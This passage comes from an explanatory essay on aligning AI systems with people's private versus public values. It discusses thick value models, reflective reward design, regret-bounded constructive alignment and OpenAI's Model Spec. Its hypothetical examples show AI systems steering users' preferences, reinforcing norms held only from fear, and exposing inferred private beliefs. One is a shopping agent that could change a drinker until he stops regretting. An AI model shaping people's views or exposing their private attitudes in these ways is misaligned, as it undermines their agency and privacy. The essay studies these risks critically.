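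Their solution is a "thick" model of value, which records why people hold a value and how it relates to their other values. In one of their methods, a language model interviews people about hard cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. If people answer "pro-life" or "pro-choice", as many would, the interviewer helps them work out what they would pay attention to in choosing their words to the girl, such as whether those words were kind or supportive. People who disagree about abortion may agree on what to pay attention to, and someone who repeats a slogan because his neighbours do may still have his own answer to this question.

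This approach still needs a safeguard against rules that people obey out of fear. Edelman and colleagues suggest several tests for telling a norm from other rules, such as whether a community accepts it, whether it helps people cooperate, or whether it came from a legitimate process. A rule obeyed out of fear could pass the test of acceptance and perhaps that of cooperation. Requiring a legitimate process would be a better safeguard, but only if people could say no without punishment. Otherwise, the 30 members might agree to the donation rule in a negotiation for the same reasons they support it in public now.

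Someone also has to decide what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues discuss one approach that leaves out merely instrumental aims, such as acquiring wealth. Suppose a member opposes the donation rule because she is saving to leave a violent husband. An interviewer that stopped at "I want to keep my money" would discard her answer, even though she has a serious reason for wanting the money.

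Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Li also warns that asking communities to define their own norms puts the burden on them, so groups without good institutions for discussion may end up with worse AI systems.

### What a person would not later reject

A developer could instead look for the attitude each person endorses. Philosophers disagree about what endorsement involves, but a system can at least ask people to think before they answer.

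Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that does this. In their main study, 21 people watched a character in a simple computer game pick apples and collect rubbish among orchards, most of which belonged to other characters. They had to decide whether it behaved respectfully. Each person worked with a language model as follows:

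1. The person commented on a few varied examples of the character's behaviour.
2. The model guessed which features the person was relying on, suggested others, and asked whether they mattered.
3. The model picked an example it was unsure how the person would judge, and asked for another explanation.
4. It then used the whole conversation to predict the person's judgements of new examples.

The predictions were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent without the reflective conversation and 50 per cent for guessing. In a second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when somebody was bound to be hurt, and the predictions were right 65 per cent of the time with the conversation and 53 per cent without it. However, a conventional model that learned from 30 of each person's own decisions reached 79 per cent there, so conversation is not always the best way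 to learn what people think. Conversation did better in the orchard study, where people disagreed more. Participants in that study used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair relied on exactly the same set.

A conversation shows what someone endorses now. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, add a condition about later, which is that people should not end up rejecting the path they took with an AI system. They write τ for the whole path, including what the system did and how the person changed, and θ_T for the person's preferences at a chosen later time T. The system may follow a policy only if

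D(τ; θ_T) < ε

where D is how dissatisfied the person is on looking back, and ε is the amount of dissatisfaction that the designers will tolerate. D is high if the person would by then prefer some other path that had been readily available.

Suppose the drinker's shopping agent measures regret from 0 to 10 and the limit is 3. In six months, he would rate his regret at 7 if the agent bought whisky every Friday and at 1 if it left the whisky out, so the agent may follow only the second plan. It has to predict both ratings because it must place the order now.

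The choice of T matters a great deal. He might be annoyed on Friday night that there is no whisky, but grateful six months later. After ten years of heavy drinking, he might no longer care about his pledge and so report little regret. Supplying the whisky would then pass the test because the system had changed him.

Kanwal and Tran therefore also limit how far a system may change someone's preferences. They compare the preferences a person is likely to develop while using the system with those the person would develop under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for a student, lessons from a human tutor. Designers cap the difference at each step and in total. As a separate condition, the system must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate. With these limits, the agent could not wait for the drinker to stop minding, if its own purchases were what changed him.

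Another of their conditions limits conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values. An agent that followed only this condition could end the drinker's conflict by helping him forget his pledge. Kanwal and Tran would rather adjust people's goals to support their deeper commitments, but somebody still has to decide which commitments are deeper. They leave open how to measure conflict, regret and influence, and describe their proposal as a starting point.

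### Doing what people ask

A developer might prefer to have the system do what people ask, without relying on any theory of what they really value. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, takes a version of this position in the October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The Spec ordinarily treats instructions as the clearest signal of what people value. But OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* adds that models also need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, explains that the model should grasp what people want instead of following their instructions word for word.

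The Spec rejects the idea that a model should override people for their own good. In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, it warns that a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants would undermine human agency. If a user asks for help sending an angry email, the model may point out that he could regret it and help him think it over. It should not act as though he has already changed his mind just because it predicts he will.

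If the drinker asks the shopping agent for "the usual" and that includes whisky, the agent could mention his pledge and ask whether he still wants the bottle. He would then have to decide for himself, as Moran says the gambler must when he is near a gaming table.

The agent's choice is harder if a user told it in January never to buy him whisky, even if he asked, and he now asks. If the agent follows the later instruction, he cannot use it to bind himself the way Ulysses used his crew. If it follows the earlier one, it may enforce a decision he has sincerely reconsidered. Waiting a day would help, because a craving would probably pass in that time and a considered change of mind would not. He could also choose the delay himself in January. Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once, so they teach little about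 difficult cases. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

People can give instructions under pressure too. An employee who knows that her manager can read her conversations with the company's AI assistant may ask it for a speech praising a policy she dislikes. The assistant should probably write the speech, since she needs it, but it should not conclude that she likes the policy.

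Instructions are least helpful when a system acts for many people. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. This order determines whose instruction comes first, but not whose values a community's rules should reflect. If the leaders of the invented community run the system and tell it to count public statements, it will report 70 in favour. To treat the other members fairly, the leaders would have to give it a different instruction.

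### Attitudes people chose to keep private

A system that follows private attitudes has to learn them, and people may have good reasons for keeping them private. Suppose a woman in a strict religious family asks her assistant late at night about the history of her scriptures, and the assistant infers that she is losing her faith. A week later, while she and her husband are planning a holiday, it suggests a talk by a well-known atheist. Her husband may now suspect that she is losing her faith, even though the assistant hasn't told him. The inference may also be wrong, since she might have been preparing to teach a class.

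According to Mowshowitz, the Spec tells the model not to reveal private information or read too much into a user's history, and to use what it knows silently or naturally where possible. Silence protects the woman from her husband but makes it harder for her to correct the assistant, because she can't see what it has inferred. She would be safer if she could view and delete its assumptions when she was alone.

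Even totals can expose people. If the invented community learns that 70 members support the donation rule in public and only 40 in private, members can infer that at least 30 of the 70 public supporters privately oppose it. All 70 then come under suspicion, including those who are sincere. But the 60 private opponents also learn that they are a majority, and some may find the courage to speak.

Survey researchers use a method called randomised response to count sensitive opinions without learning who holds them. Each member secretly tosses a coin. Anyone who gets heads says "I oppose the rule", whatever they think, and anyone who gets tails tells the truth. A member who says she opposes the rule may be saying so only because she got heads. If 60 of 100 members oppose the rule, about 80 will say they do, because roughly half of the other 40 will get heads. The system can work backwards from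 the 80 to estimate the 60.

With 100 people, chance would typically put this estimate off by about six, which is too much when one or two members could decide the result. In a country of millions, the error would be a tiny share of the population. But the method only counts opinions, so it cannot show which opponents would endorse the rule on reflection, or why. A system that needs to know that has to ask people further questions, and should let them decline to answer without treating their silence as opposition.

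### Norms that people uphold only from fear

A system that follows public commitments has less reason to pry, but it can help sustain a norm that people uphold only out of fear. Suppose the community's leaders shun anyone who objects to the donation rule. The system counts 70 supporters and adopts the rule. It reminds members to pay, writes notices about why giving matters, and tells newcomers that the community believes in generosity. A member with doubts now hears the same message from her assistant and her neighbours. A few of the 30 open opponents may then give in, as Kuran's model predicts. If next year's count rises to 75, the system will treat the increase as evidence that the rule is popular.

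Limits on influence don't solve this problem. Kanwal and Tran accept that using no intervention as a baseline works badly where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. They also discuss a stricter safeguard that lets a system act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every set of preferences the person might have. Doing nothing always passes this test, so a cautious system would often do nothing. That would leave both the donation rule and the fear behind it unchanged.

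Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to tell moral progress from arbitrary change. Their example is the rejection of slavery, which looks like a shift in taste if a system records only what people preferred before and after. A system that had learned its norms from respectable opinion in Huck Finn's Missouri would have helped Miss Watson get Jim back. It might have done the same if it had learned from people's private feelings, because many of them believed in slavery and didn't uphold it only out of fear.

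A community can make its norms easier to change. The donation rule could expire after a year unless members renewed it in a secret vote. The system could help members write objections as readily as it helps the leaders write notices, and never report who asked for that help. If support stayed high once objecting was safe, the leaders would have better evidence that members valued the rule.

### Does helping people reflect also steer them?

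Reflection seems to let people settle the conflict for themselves, but a system that helps them reflect has to choose which questions to ask. Blair and colleagues found that their model's suggestions changed what some participants meant by respect. Five of the 21 participants said seeing the alternatives had led them to reconsider, while others kept their original view.

Participants judged the test examples after they had talked to the model. If the conversation moved someone towards a feature the model had suggested, the model would predict that person's judgements better. Some of the improvement in accuracy from 59 to 68 per cent may therefore have come from changing people's views rather than understanding them. The researchers could have checked this by also asking participants to judge some of the examples before the conversation.

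Some influence is unavoidable. Kanwal and Tran point out that asking people for their preferences helps to form them, and the same is true when a friend asks. A friend who says "Have you thought about your children?" is steering the drinker, who may be glad of it. But friends have different biases, which partly cancel out across a community. If one AI system talks to all 100 members and gives slightly too much weight to generosity, it will push them all in the same direction.

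Edelman and colleagues also warn that, over a long conversation, it becomes hard to tell what a user wanted from what the model suggested and the user merely accepted. The Swedish experiments on choice blindness suggest that the user's opinion may then shift to match the suggestion. Newsroom America reports a relevant safeguard in the Model Spec, under which the model should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and should not infer such a request from a guess about what people want to hear.

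Developers could measure steering directly by randomly assigning members to two versions of the system, one that begins with the good the donations would do and one that begins with what members would have to give up. Suppose that, among people who support the rule only in public, 60 per cent endorse it after talking to the first version and 20 per cent after talking to the second. For the 30 such people in the example, that would mean 18 or 6 endorsements, bringing the total to 58 or 46. Whether the rule passed would then depend on what the system raised first, so neither total would represent the community's considered opinion.

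If the two versions gave nearly the same result, the developers would have more reason to trust it, though both versions could share a bias. A month later, the developers could also ask the members to explain their view, without the system's help, to someone who disagreed. A member who had only gone along with the system's suggestions might have little to say.
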